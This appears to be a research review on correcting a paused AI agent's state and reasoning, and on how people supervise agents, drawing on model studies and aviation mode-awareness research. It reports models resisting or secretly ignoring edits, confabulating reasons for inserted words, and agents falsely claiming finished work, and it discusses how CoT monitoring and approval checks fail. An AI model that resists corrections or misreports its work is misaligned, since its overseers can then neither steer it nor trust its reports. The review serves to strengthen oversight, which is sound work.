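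Noticing an edit and resisting it also seem to depend on different things. When Wang and colleagues had another model reword the inserted reasoning, Claude models noticed it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed and depended mainly on content. All eight models in this experiment were more likely to resist text that argued against their usual choice than text that argued for it. A reviewer's clumsy wording might therefore reveal an edit without making the agent reject it. An agent will probably resist a budget cut less than these models resisted the inserted reasoning, because a model has no settled preference between 4,500 and 6,000 euros.

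Asking a model whether it meant to write something can also produce a wrong answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but forced a random word into the reply. When asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then altered the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. While the model read the text before the forced word, Lindsey added the activation pattern for that word. This made Claude Opus 4.1 more likely to claim the word as its own, and it invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the pattern after the forced word did not have this effect. The model seems to have checked the word against what its earlier processing had made likely. Reviewers edit text, not activations, but a model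 might similarly accept an edited note as its own if the note fits everything around it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used large open models to repeat another of Lindsey's experiments, in which a model has to report when researchers add a concept to its activations. The models could often detect that something was unusual without identifying the concept, and guessed common words such as "apple". If the same is true of edited text, an agent could correctly suspect a change but misidentify which entry was edited.

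### New information in the middle of reasoning

An edit can fail even when the agent sees it. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted open models partway through mathematics and coding problems and gave them new information. In one coding problem, a jury could award each band a score from 0 to *y*, and the update changed the lowest score to 1. The researchers inserted updates from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning the model would otherwise have written. Every update changed the correct answer, so a model that ignored it would get the problem wrong.

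Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates arrived late. For updates that arrived 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, though the models mostly doubted the update. In the jury problem, one model kept returning to the original statement that scores started at 0 and questioned whether the correction was right. The models made such errors even though their standing instructions told them to expect and use updates. These errors were more common in mathematics than in coding, and GPT-OSS made few of them.

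It helped to follow the update with a short passage, written in the model's own voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions, but competition mathematics and coding remained harder with an interruption than without one. A reworded version of the passage worked about equally well. Putting the update in a new user message worked slightly less well than adding the passage, but better than inserting the update into the reasoning with no explanation.

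Even with the extra work, the models usually wrote less in total than if they had started again. On coding problems, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning. Adding information can therefore require less reasoning than restarting, provided the model uses it.

When the researchers told models to answer faster, some stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy on the harder tasks fell by up to 30%. When the researchers cut the reasoning off completely, models sometimes continued it inside the final answer, making the answer up to ten times as long. So a reviewer who resumes the booking agent with "just finish quickly" may get careless purchases, even if every figure in the agent's state is right.

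The late updates in this study interrupted the model partway through its reasoning. A reviewer who pauses an agent between actions is in a better position, because the model starts new reasoning with the update already in its context. The study's worst figures may therefore overstate how hard it is for such an agent to follow an edit. It still makes sense to correct the budget before the agent has compared dozens of fares against the old limit.

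### False claims and true corrections

A model that accepted every edit would repeat its reviewers' mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested how well nine open models recovered from bad text in their reasoning. They used mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had already solved. At five points in the reasoning, they made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times from the altered text, and they counted it as robust if most of its answers were correct.

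The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest was noticeably weaker and early changes did more harm. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model's next sentence began "Wait, no", and it went back to the original problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps in a row, with time to reason between them.

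Recovering from a false fact took more reasoning. Eight of the models wrote 11% to 66% more than before, and the ninth wrote nearly five times as much. An agent that reaches the right result after a bad edit may still cost more and take longer.

Expressing doubt seems to be an important part of how models recover. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. That share rose sharply after most of the edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

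Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Von Recum and colleagues had another model reword the reasoning so far without changing its meaning, which removed many of the hesitations. The share of doubtful sentences afterwards fell to about 8%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. A reviewer who tidies an agent's notes could do similar damage by deleting a line such as "not sure about this fare, check again".

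Models also resist true corrections. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about internet technical standards. When a model's reasoning led to a false answer, they edited the reasoning to correct it. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% led to a correct answer. Even if every correct answer followed an accepted edit, fewer than a third of the accepted edits fixed the answer.

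In some failures, the model adopted the correction but kept other errors, while in others it rejected the correction and introduced new false claims. Edits near the beginning of the reasoning had more effect than later ones, which is consistent with the interruption experiments, where late updates caused harm.

In both studies, models often returned to the answer they would have given without the edit. The studies seem to disagree about how easily an edit can change a model's answer, probably because they selected different questions. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that the models could solve, so returning to the original answer meant getting it right, while Lu and colleagues chose cases where the original answer was wrong.

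The booking agent has to rely on the text in its state for this customer's budget, because the model didn't learn that budget in training. If the agent goes back to 1,150 euros, a leftover entry in the state is a more likely cause than the model's training. Edits that contradict what a model learned in training may be harder to maintain. For example, if a reviewer notes that an airline changed its baggage rules last week, the model might still go back to the old rules after a few steps.

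### When the answer does not depend on the written reasoning

An edit to an agent's chain of thought can also fail because the model's output never depended on that text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tested this by replacing the activations for a model's written reasoning with activations from a run without reasoning. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the reference answer and compared the drop with the effect of replacing activations elsewhere in the prompt. A score of 0 meant that replacing the reasoning had no more effect than replacing other text, and a score of 1 meant that only the reasoning mattered.

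Four of the eight questions scored 0, including both factual ones, and the highest score was 0.56, on a logic problem. These numbers deserve little weight because the experiment used only eight questions and a tiny model with half a billion parameters. It illustrates how an answer can bypass the written reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a modern agent.

Task difficulty appears to affect whether an agent follows an edit. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave 11 models questions with hints. The models often used simple hints without acknowledging them in their reasoning, but they followed hints that needed real calculation barely more often than chance would predict. The experiment tested what models disclose rather than whether edits work, but the results fit the idea that models depend more on written reasoning when a task is too hard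 to do without it.

If a reviewer deletes "at most 1,150 each" from the reasoning but leaves the old budget in place, a strong model can easily divide the 4,600 euros left from that budget by four and reach the same limit without writing it down. A long comparison of routes and dates is harder to reconstruct, so an edit there is more likely to affect the result.

Where an edit falls in the reasoning may also matter. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that altering the end of a model's reasoning can make it ignore the correct steps before that point. Mouseli and Moayedi's locked-file agents also seemed to follow the conclusion and plan in their reasoning more than the individual facts. A reviewer who corrects a fact should therefore correct the conclusion as well. If a reviewer mistypes a conclusion, the agent may follow the error even though the earlier steps are correct.

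### Editing a description of the model's internal activity

If written reasoning is an unreliable place to intervene, reviewers could instead change the activations behind it. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) did this by editing text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes activations in words and the other turns a description back into activations. Someone can edit the description and use the difference between the original and edited versions to steer the model being studied.

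VERS aims to stop a reasoning model from checking its work unnecessarily. It has four steps:

1. Take one solved problem and find the 35 places where the model was about to express doubt.
2. Describe the activations at each place. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next.
3. Replace that paragraph with a prediction that the model will simply continue, then turn both descriptions back into activations.
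4. Average the 35 differences into a single direction, *N*, and add it at paragraph breaks while the model works on other problems.

The addition follows the formula

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖*N*,

where *h* is the model's internal state at that point, ‖*h*‖ is its size and α sets the strength. On the small Qwen3 model that Vitenko used for most tests, α was 1, so the addition was as large as the state itself.

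On easy school mathematics, VERS reduced the text the model generated by 45.8% and its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On a harder set of problems, the reductions were 31.3% and 3.05 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size. VERS had no way to separate useful checks from useless ones. In the example Vitenko used to build the direction, one of the doubts had exposed a real error, an area of 624 where the problem gave 288.

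The descriptions were also imperfect. One quoted a sentence the model had never written, although its meaning was close. The second model reconstructed activations from reasoning much less accurately than those from web pages and chats. Vitenko did not test whether generic text would have worked as well, so the results do not show that a description has to be right for an edit to work.

This method is still far from being a practical way to correct an agent mid-task. The edits in VERS made a model less cautious in general, whereas a reviewer usually wants to change one fact. Suppressing doubt after an edit could even be harmful, because doubt seems to help models recover from bad text. The method also needs access to a model's activations, which users of closed models do not have.

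### From single questions to long runs

Single-question tests are good at isolating the effect of one change because the researcher knows the right answer, can repeat the test thousands of times and can keep everything else the same. An agent, by contrast, calls its model many times, receives results from tools and carries a long history that may contain other copies of the old value.

Repeated calls can turn a small weakness into a large one. Suppose that each time the booking agent calls its model, there is a 2% chance that it goes back to the old limit. If the calls were independent, the chance of at least one lapse in 50 calls would be

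1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The 2% is invented, and real calls are not independent. Once the agent has written "at most 775" in its own plan, later calls can copy the new figure, which lowers the risk. But if one call puts 1,150 back into the plan, later calls can copy that instead. A model that follows an edit in 98% of single-question tests could therefore be reliable or unreliable when it runs as an agent.

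Tools can also correct an agent, which these tests don't capture because they consist of a single question with no tools. For example, if the payment system refuses any ticket over 775 euros, the agent immediately gets evidence that the old limit no longer applies.

Experiments with agents have had mixed results so far. In Chae and colleagues' simulations, a supply-chain assistant usually followed an unannounced correction, even when its memory still contained an outdated conclusion. But Mouseli and Moayedi's small models could give the edited answer about a locked file and then act as they had before the edit.

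Wang and colleagues also gave models long records of coding agents fixing real software bugs, some from the model under test and some from other models, and asked each model whether the earlier messages were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the coding records but was close to guessing on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

Much of this apparent skill came from clues that had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a record as their own if the agent in it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every record, including most of its own successful ones. The testing software had left hidden formatting marks in some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the marks as evidence, and its answers changed when the researchers removed them.

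These tests replaced entire runs, but a reviewer usually changes only a few entries, so the rates do not carry over. The tests do show that long histories contain clues that a single question lacks. An editing tool that adds its own tags or changes a message's format could reveal an edit the model would otherwise have missed, or make it suspect one that never happened.

### Telling the agent or editing silently

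A reviewer can tell the agent what has changed or leave it to notice the edit itself. None of these studies compared the two approaches on the same paused agent, but together they give some reasons to prefer one.

The advantage of a silent edit, if it is correct and complete, is that the agent reads 4,500 as the budget and has no competing claim to weigh, unlike the models that kept weighing an update against the original problem. The agent probably won't notice anything unusual either. But if the reviewer has missed an entry, the agent has two figures and no way to tell which is newer.

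A general warning that "parts of this history may have been edited" is probably the worst choice. When Wang and colleagues warned models about inserted text, the models noticed and resisted more insertions but also raised more false alarms about untouched text. A warning also does little to help an agent find the edit, as the failed searches for deleted and paraphrased steps show. A warned agent might distrust the correct record of its first two purchases and buy those tickets again.

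A specific notice avoids most of this. The reviewer could edit the entries and then add: "The customer lowered the total budget to 4,500 euros today. I have updated your notes and plan. Two tickets are already booked, and the limit for each of the other four is 775 euros." This notice identifies the current figure, its source and what has stayed the same.

Wu and colleagues' results support stating where a change came from. However, their most effective wording had the model claim to have verified the update when it had checked nothing. In a real run, that would add a false statement to the record. It could also make the agent less likely to question the update and catch a reviewer's typing error. An ordinary message from the reviewer is the better choice, even if it works slightly less well. The message should say that someone has confirmed the new budget only if that is true.

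Disclosure also affects how the agent explains itself later. If a traveler asks why it rejected a direct flight at 950 euros, a silently edited agent would probably answer as if the budget had always been 4,500 euros. It could also invent a reason for an entry the reviewer wrote, much as Claude did for the forced words. If the history includes a notice of the edit, the agent can at least report that the customer reduced the budget partway through.

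A notice of the edit also helps people who rely on the agent. A manager who remembers approving 6,000 euros and finds no trace of a change may blame the agent for ignoring instructions, or suspect that someone has tampered with the record. With a notice, the manager can tell the reviewer's decisions from the agent's. This is a judgment about good record-keeping, since none of the studies measured how disclosure affects people's trust in an agent.

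Silent edits are still useful to researchers who alter a model's reasoning to see how it behaves. They often need the edit to go unnoticed, because a model that detects signs of a test may act differently. A reviewer who discloses an edit may also need to withhold some details. If the agent read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions, quoting them in the notice would expose the model to them again. The reviewer can delete the instructions and write only that the page contained untrusted text and that the agent should not open it again.

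## Checking the result and avoiding false assurance

Telling an agent about an edit does not guarantee that it will follow the edit, so the reviewer also has to check the result. The most obvious checks are weak because they don't show how the agent will act. For example, after lowering the booking agent's budget, the reviewer sees 4,500 euros on the screen and asks the agent what its budget is. The agent answers "4,500", and the reviewer turns to other work, but an hour later the agent pays 950 euros for a ticket.

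Everything the reviewer saw was accurate, but none of it was good evidence of what the agent would do next. No published experiment seems to have measured how often this kind of false assurance follows an edit to a paused agent. The closest evidence comes from studies of pilots in simulators, people using a forecasting model, and developers supervising coding agents.

### Three checks on the new budget

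The reviewer can check whether the stored value has changed, whether the agent can state the new value, and whether the agent follows it in its next relevant action. An edit can pass the first two checks but fail the third.

| Check | How to do it | Result that shows failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored value changed | Reopen the saved state and read the budget and everything calculated from it | The budget is still 6,000, or is 10,500 because a reducer added the two figures, or the note still allows 1,150 a ticket | The software may not send the new value to the model |
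| The agent can state the new value | Ask how much it can spend on each remaining ticket | It answers 1,150 or 1,125 | It may still act on its old plan |
| The next relevant action obeys the new value | Hold its next purchase request and compare the price with 775 | It requests the 950-euro ticket | A later action may go back to the old limit |

An agent would answer 1,125 if it treated the 4,500 euros as money still to be spent and divided it by four. The trip could then cost 5,900 euros, including the 1,400 already spent. Asking only for the budget would not reveal this mistake, because the agent could copy "4,500" from its state. It can also copy the correct answer, 775, if the reviewer has already written it in a notice. A better question is how much will be left if the next ticket costs 700 euros, to which the correct answer is 2,400.

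Even a correct answer doesn't guarantee the right action, as Mouseli and Moayedi found with the locked files.

The third check is stronger, but only if the action could reveal a failure. A request for a 700-euro ticket falls within both the old limit and the new one, so it is no evidence that the edit worked. The reviewer needs to see what the agent does with a fare between 775 and 1,150 euros, which only the old limit allows.

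The reviewer could run such a test in a fork with the purchase tool switched off, by offering the agent a direct flight at 950 euros and a slower one at 740. Running the same test with the old budget would help show whether the edit made the difference. If the agent picks the slower flight under both budgets, the reviewer has learned little. Any questions about the budget also belong in a separate fork, because the agent's answer becomes part of the conversation and could remind it of the limit.

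One successful test is weak evidence, since a model can act differently on the same text. An agent that broke the limit in a quarter of runs would pass a single test 75% of the time, but ten independent tests in a row only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

### What pilots check after a mode change

Pilots often don't check that a mode has changed, even when they changed it themselves. Björklund and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 professional pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The modes changed 418 times, and pilots caused 247 of the changes. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, reports that pilots didn't look at the mode display after about 40% of the changes. They looked within ten seconds after 47% of the changes, and between ten and twenty seconds after the remaining 13%. Björklund and colleagues found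 no significant difference between changes the pilots had made and automatic ones.

Björklund and colleagues found that crews kept track of the autopilot in various ways and relied little on the mode display, so a pilot who didn't look at the display had not necessarily lost track. A pilot can call out the current mode, and an agent can state its budget when asked, without anyone working out what will happen next.

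Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens examined whether pilots understood the modes they looked at. They recruited ten captains and ten first officers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for two US airlines. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) explains that each pilot flew a simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles that included changes to the runway, speed and altitude. The researchers also put false mode names on the display.

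Pilots spent an average of only 2.5% of their time looking at the mode display, according to Sarter. Each glance lasted about 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each of the three false mode names, but only one pilot noticed, once, that a false name did not fit the situation.

The false names did not affect the aircraft, so a pilot watching its speed and altitude would have seen nothing wrong. But when the pilots entered a new cruising altitude in the same flight, the automation switched to a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent by itself. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was active before the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the wrong mode's name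 and done nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

The nine pilots may not have registered which mode the display showed, or may have read it correctly without knowing what that mode would do. Mumaw and Billman describe several ways people can look at something without understanding it. A pilot may be thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio while looking at a display. People can also miss something in plain view because they are concentrating on something else or expect to see what is normally there. Before a crash in Spain, a visual check of the wing flaps did not reveal that they were in the wrong position for takeoff.

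A reviewer can make the same mistakes while reading an agent's state. Someone who expects to see 4,500 may not notice 5,400, and someone who reads the figure correctly may not know that the agent takes its limit from another entry.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the best test of awareness, since it normally requires a pilot to notice the mode, understand it and anticipate its effect. They still recommend asking pilots what they understood, because a pilot can take the right action for the wrong reason. Similarly, the booking agent might choose a 740-euro ticket only because it leaves at a convenient time.

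### When the right number is in the wrong mode

Pilots who do watch the aircraft's behavior may still react too late. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, tested this after a fatal Airbus A320 crash near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators suspected that the crew had selected the wrong descent mode. Pilots used the same knob for two modes, and the original display showed both values as two digits, so "−32" could mean a gentle descent at an angle of 3.2 degrees or a very steep one at 3,200 feet per minute.

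Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator at MIT. They called out the settings they wanted, and an experimenter acting as the second pilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter deliberately selected 3,200 feet per minute instead of 3.2 degrees. The results were as follows:

- One pilot noticed at once and asked for the right mode.
- One took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet.
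- Six took control only about 500 feet above the ground, roughly nine seconds from impact at that rate of descent.
- Four did nothing before the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

None of the pilots had checked which mode the experimenter selected. All noticed the rapid descent and were confused by it, but several thought it was normal for the mode they had requested. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which addressed the effects of the wrong mode without changing it. A reviewer makes a similar mistake by rejecting one expensive ticket after another without asking why the agent keeps proposing them.

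The error was probably harder to detect in the experiment than it would be on a real flight. None of the pilots had flown an A320, and the instructions drew their attention to the view ahead. There was no ground proximity warning, and the second pilot introduced the error instead of helping. Johnson and Pritchett expected a normal crew to recognize the problem sooner.

A reviewer may enter a correct number in the wrong field, such as the total budget of 4,500 euros in a field that holds the amount left. The number looks right on the screen, but the agent will use it to calculate a limit of 1,125 euros a ticket, which is too high. The agent's behavior can also reveal the mistake too late, because the ticket may be nonrefundable by the time the reviewer sees the purchase.

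### Whether making a change creates too much confidence

Being able to change a system can make people more willing to rely on it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied this with a statistical forecasting model in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In the first of three experiments, 288 participants predicted how 20 high school students had scored on a mathematics test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told participants that the model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

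One group had to choose between using all of the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. The fourth group saw all the predictions and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify its predictions, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In the second experiment, the size of the changes they could make had little effect on their choice. In the third, people who could modify the predictions were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better, and more likely to use an algorithm again.

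These results give some reason to worry about how people review agents. If people respond to having some control but hardly care how much, a reviewer who changes one number in an agent's plan might become more confident in the rest without checking it.

However, the experiments do not show that the added confidence was misplaced. The model was useful, so people made better forecasts when they relied on it more. Their adjustments also took effect automatically, whereas an edit may not change what an agent does. To measure false assurance, researchers would have to make some edits fail and ask people how sure they were that each one had worked. The chance to make changes also does not always raise confidence. In the experiment on agents' plans, people who could edit were less confident in the plans but no better at judging which ones to trust.

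### How closely people supervise agents

Survey evidence suggests that developers check coding agents' actions selectively. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, but 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without close review.

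Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% often approved some of the agent's actions without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% versus 43%). These figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers.

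The survey also gives a reason not to rely on an agent's own report. About 41% of the developers often saw agents claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. A message such as "I have updated the budget throughout the plan" could be wrong in the same way.

Usage data suggest that approval can become a habit. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate does not by itself prove carelessness. Users do object to some proposals, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

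In a more direct test that Anthropic also reports, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval requests with automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, the decline during long sessions fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention after approving many requests.

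This is a problem for the third check, which may reach the reviewer as just another approval request. If "Buy ticket, 950 euros" is the sixtieth request of the day, the reviewer may well approve it out of habit. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones. The first purchase after an edit would be a sensible milestone.

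People care about approving actions they can't undo. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it had to email a professor, rating that wish 4.65 out of 5 on average. Some regretted letting an agent act without a preview even when they rated the result a success. But people who want to be asked may still not read each request carefully after dozens of them.

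### How taking part can improve oversight

Editing and supervising an agent can also teach people how it works and help them catch errors. Someone who has worked out the 775-euro limit by hand is more likely to notice that a 950-euro fare is too expensive than someone who only clicked "approve". In the plan-editing experiment, checking each action raised accuracy on the Japan trip task, even for people who could not edit the plan.

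Experienced users of Claude Code seem to let it act without approval more often, but also to interrupt it more. According to The Decoder's account of Anthropic's usage data, new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range, interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving every step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with this, but they do not show how many serious errors users missed.

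Knowledge of the task seems to help too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, experts achieved success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of theirs, compared with 4% for novices. Novices also gave up more often. However, Claude judged each user's expertise from the conversation, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse, so a user who happened to make successful corrections might have looked more expert.

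The kind of participation affects how carefully people check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. But the pilots Björklund studied were no more likely to verify a mode change when they had caused it themselves.

A reviewer can contribute more by writing down a prediction before resuming the agent, such as "the next purchase request will be for 775 euros or less", because this gives them something specific to compare with the agent's behavior. A study of A320 crews offers some indirect support for searching systematically. The researchers told the pilots that a malfunction would occur, but not that it would be a fuel leak. Sarter reports that crews who checked the instruments in a structured way found and corrected the leak faster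 and more accurately.

### What an edit log should hold

If the agent does buy the 950-euro ticket, an investigator will want to know whether the agent ignored the edit or the reviewer made a mistake. The purchase record alone cannot answer this, because several mistakes lead to the same result:

| What the log shows | Where the mistake occurred |
|---|---|
| The reviewer typed 5,400 instead of 4,500, and the agent worked out a limit of 1,000 | The reviewer's edit, which the agent followed |
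| The reviewer typed 4,500, but the model received 6,000 | The software that built the prompt, or an old copy that the reviewer missed |
| The model received the 775-euro limit and requested the ticket anyway | The model's decision |
| A person then approved that request with the limit visible on the screen | The model's decision and the person's approval |

To tell these cases apart, the log needs to hold:

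- the old and new value of every entry that changed, including deleted text, with the checkpoints before and after
- who made each change, when and why, and whether a person, the agent or another program made it
- the full prompt the model received after the edit, with the model version, tools, standing instructions and permission settings
- the model's original output, including any request that someone later altered
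- each approval, with the name of the person and what the screen showed, or the rule that approved the action automatically
- what the agent did in the outside world, and the results of the reviewer's checks

Checkpoints supply part of the edit log, but LangGraph attributes each edit to a step in the graph, so the log should also name the person responsible. It should be stored separately, where neither the agent nor the reviewer can rewrite it. Otherwise, someone correcting a mistake in the agent's history could also erase the evidence of who made it.

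The prompt and the resulting request are stronger evidence than the model's reasoning, which the log may not contain in readable form, as with Claude.

Working out afterwards who wrote what is much harder than recording it at the time. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model read each conversation and attribute the main decisions to the user or to Claude. By this count, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. This method depends on knowing who wrote each part of the conversation. If a reviewer rewrote one of the agent's notes without recording the change, a person or model reading the conversation later would probably attribute the reviewer's decision to the agent.

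Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing their agents' actions, so many teams would have few records to give an investigator.

A good log can show who decided what, but people may still disagree about who was responsible, as Mahon and Chippindale did after the Erebus crash. They disagreed partly over what the crew had believed about the route, so an edit log should record what each person saw as well as what changed.

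## Interface designs for editing a running agent

A log can help people understand a failed edit afterwards, but a better editing screen might prevent it. Aviation has decades of experience designing such screens, although its computers follow fixed rules. Tests of screens for editing agents are recent and small, and most cover a whole tool at once, so they rarely show which feature helped.

### Drafts that take effect only on approval

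A reviewer who edits live state may not see what a change does until the agent is using it. Flight management systems avoid this by holding a changed route as a draft. On Boeing airliners, the aircraft stays on the old route while the map shows the new one as a dashed line. The pilot compares the two, then either presses a key marked EXEC to activate the new route or erases the draft. Airbus airliners have a similar "temporary" flight plan. The draft adds a map check and a keypress to a route change, and a pilot who forgets the keypress stays on the old route.

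Showing an edit as a draft before it takes effect helps only if someone checks the draft. The Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali showed route changes as drafts, and its crew still executed a route to the wrong beacon.

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, clicking and typing. The tool labels each plan as a draft, a proposal or locked. During a run, a person can correct the agent by rewriting a step, typing an instruction or drawing on a screenshot. PLOVER turns an instruction or drawing into a proposed plan, shows it beside the current plan with a summary of the changed steps, and waits for approval.

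PLOVER treats the plan at time *t* as a pair, *P*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *U*ₜ), where *C*ₜ is the list of completed steps and *U*ₜ the list of pending ones. Every update must satisfy

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ,

so a correction can change only what the agent has yet to do. In the booking agent, this rule would keep the two purchases in the plan however clumsily the reviewer rewrote the rest. It would also preserve a mistake in the completed steps, such as a missing duplicate purchase.

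Venkatesan and colleagues tested PLOVER on 38 computer tasks that a Claude model had failed in an earlier evaluation. PLOVER completed 12 on its own. The paper's first author then stepped in on the other 26, about twice per task, usually with a correction that took less than 30 seconds. With these corrections, 17 runs succeeded fully, six succeeded partly and three failed.

Ordinary users would probably do worse, and Venkatesan and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. They also did not rerun the 26 tasks without help. Some of these might have succeeded on a second attempt, since 12 of the original 38 "failures" had succeeded on a fresh attempt with PLOVER.

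PLOVER lets a person take over the mouse and keyboard but does not add those actions to the plan. This gap matters for side effects because a reviewer could buy a ticket by hand and leave the agent with a plan that still includes buying it.

### A second pilot and a fixed routine

Someone who has just typed a wrong number may well misread it in the draft too. Airlines therefore have the other pilot check important entries. Some teach a routine known as CAMI, after its four steps:

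1. Confirm the entry with the other pilot.
2. Activate it.
3. Monitor the mode display and the aircraft to see that the automation does what the crew intended.
4. Intervene if it does not.

For the booking agent, a colleague would compare the new budget with the customer's message before the reviewer applied the edit. The reviewer would then check the next purchase request and stop the run if the price was too high.

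Flight crews still miss many errors. In *ACT ARC Recommendation 17-8* (2017), an FAA advisory committee cites a sample of errors in entering data or using the automation. Pilots did not notice 44% of them. The committee does not say how many of those entries a second pilot had checked, so the figure does not measure how well cross-checking works.

The committee also recommends training pilots to ask whether a value is roughly reasonable. A reviewer making the same check would catch a budget of 45,000 euros but probably not one of 5,400. If a system does not engage as expected, the committee wants crews to be able to return to the previous state or disconnect the system before working out what went wrong. Similarly, a reviewer whose edit has no effect could go back to the last good checkpoint instead of making a second edit on top of the first.

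A second check takes another person's time, and that person can also develop approval fatigue. It makes sense to save second checks for edits that affect money or anything else the agent cannot undo.

### Displays of what the system will do

Mode displays address a different failure, in which the person does not know what the machine is set to do. Making a change more noticeable does not solve the problem. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, even though the display briefly drew a green box around each new mode.

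Boeing designers proposed cutting the number of modes from about 25 to seven. The new labels describe the aircraft's path, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN, so pilots do not have to memorize rules for each mode. The display also shows whether the aircraft is following targets from the programmed route or from the panel, and it adds a "preview line" for targets that pilots enter on the panel. Rosenkrans gives no test results for this design.

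A more modest redesign did get a simulator test. It kept the usual mode names but added a green border around each value the automation was controlling, such as speed or altitude. Twelve pilots and eight aerospace professionals watched simulated Boeing 777 flights with both displays. With the borders, they rested their eyes on each point for less time and reported a lower workload. The borders made the display easier to take in. However, participants only had to call out changes in the mode text, not explain what a new mode would do, so the experiment did not test whether they understood the automation better.

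An agent's editing screen could put a border around the budget only if the software will include that value in the next prompt to the model. A reviewer who typed 4,500 and saw no border would know that the edit would not reach the model. The border would not show whether the model would act on the number, and nobody seems to have tested such a display.

Every extra indicator also takes some of the reviewer's attention. Shome and colleagues list an overwhelming amount of communication as one of the five main barriers that users of commercial agents faced.

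### Searching a design for confusing states

Developers can find some mode problems before anyone uses the product. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) shows how, using a car's cruise control as an example. Degani had set it to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then pressed the gas pedal to drive at 60 and forgot it was on. About ten miles later, he took an exit and let the car slow down. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again and drove the car into a normally busy intersection that was empty that night.

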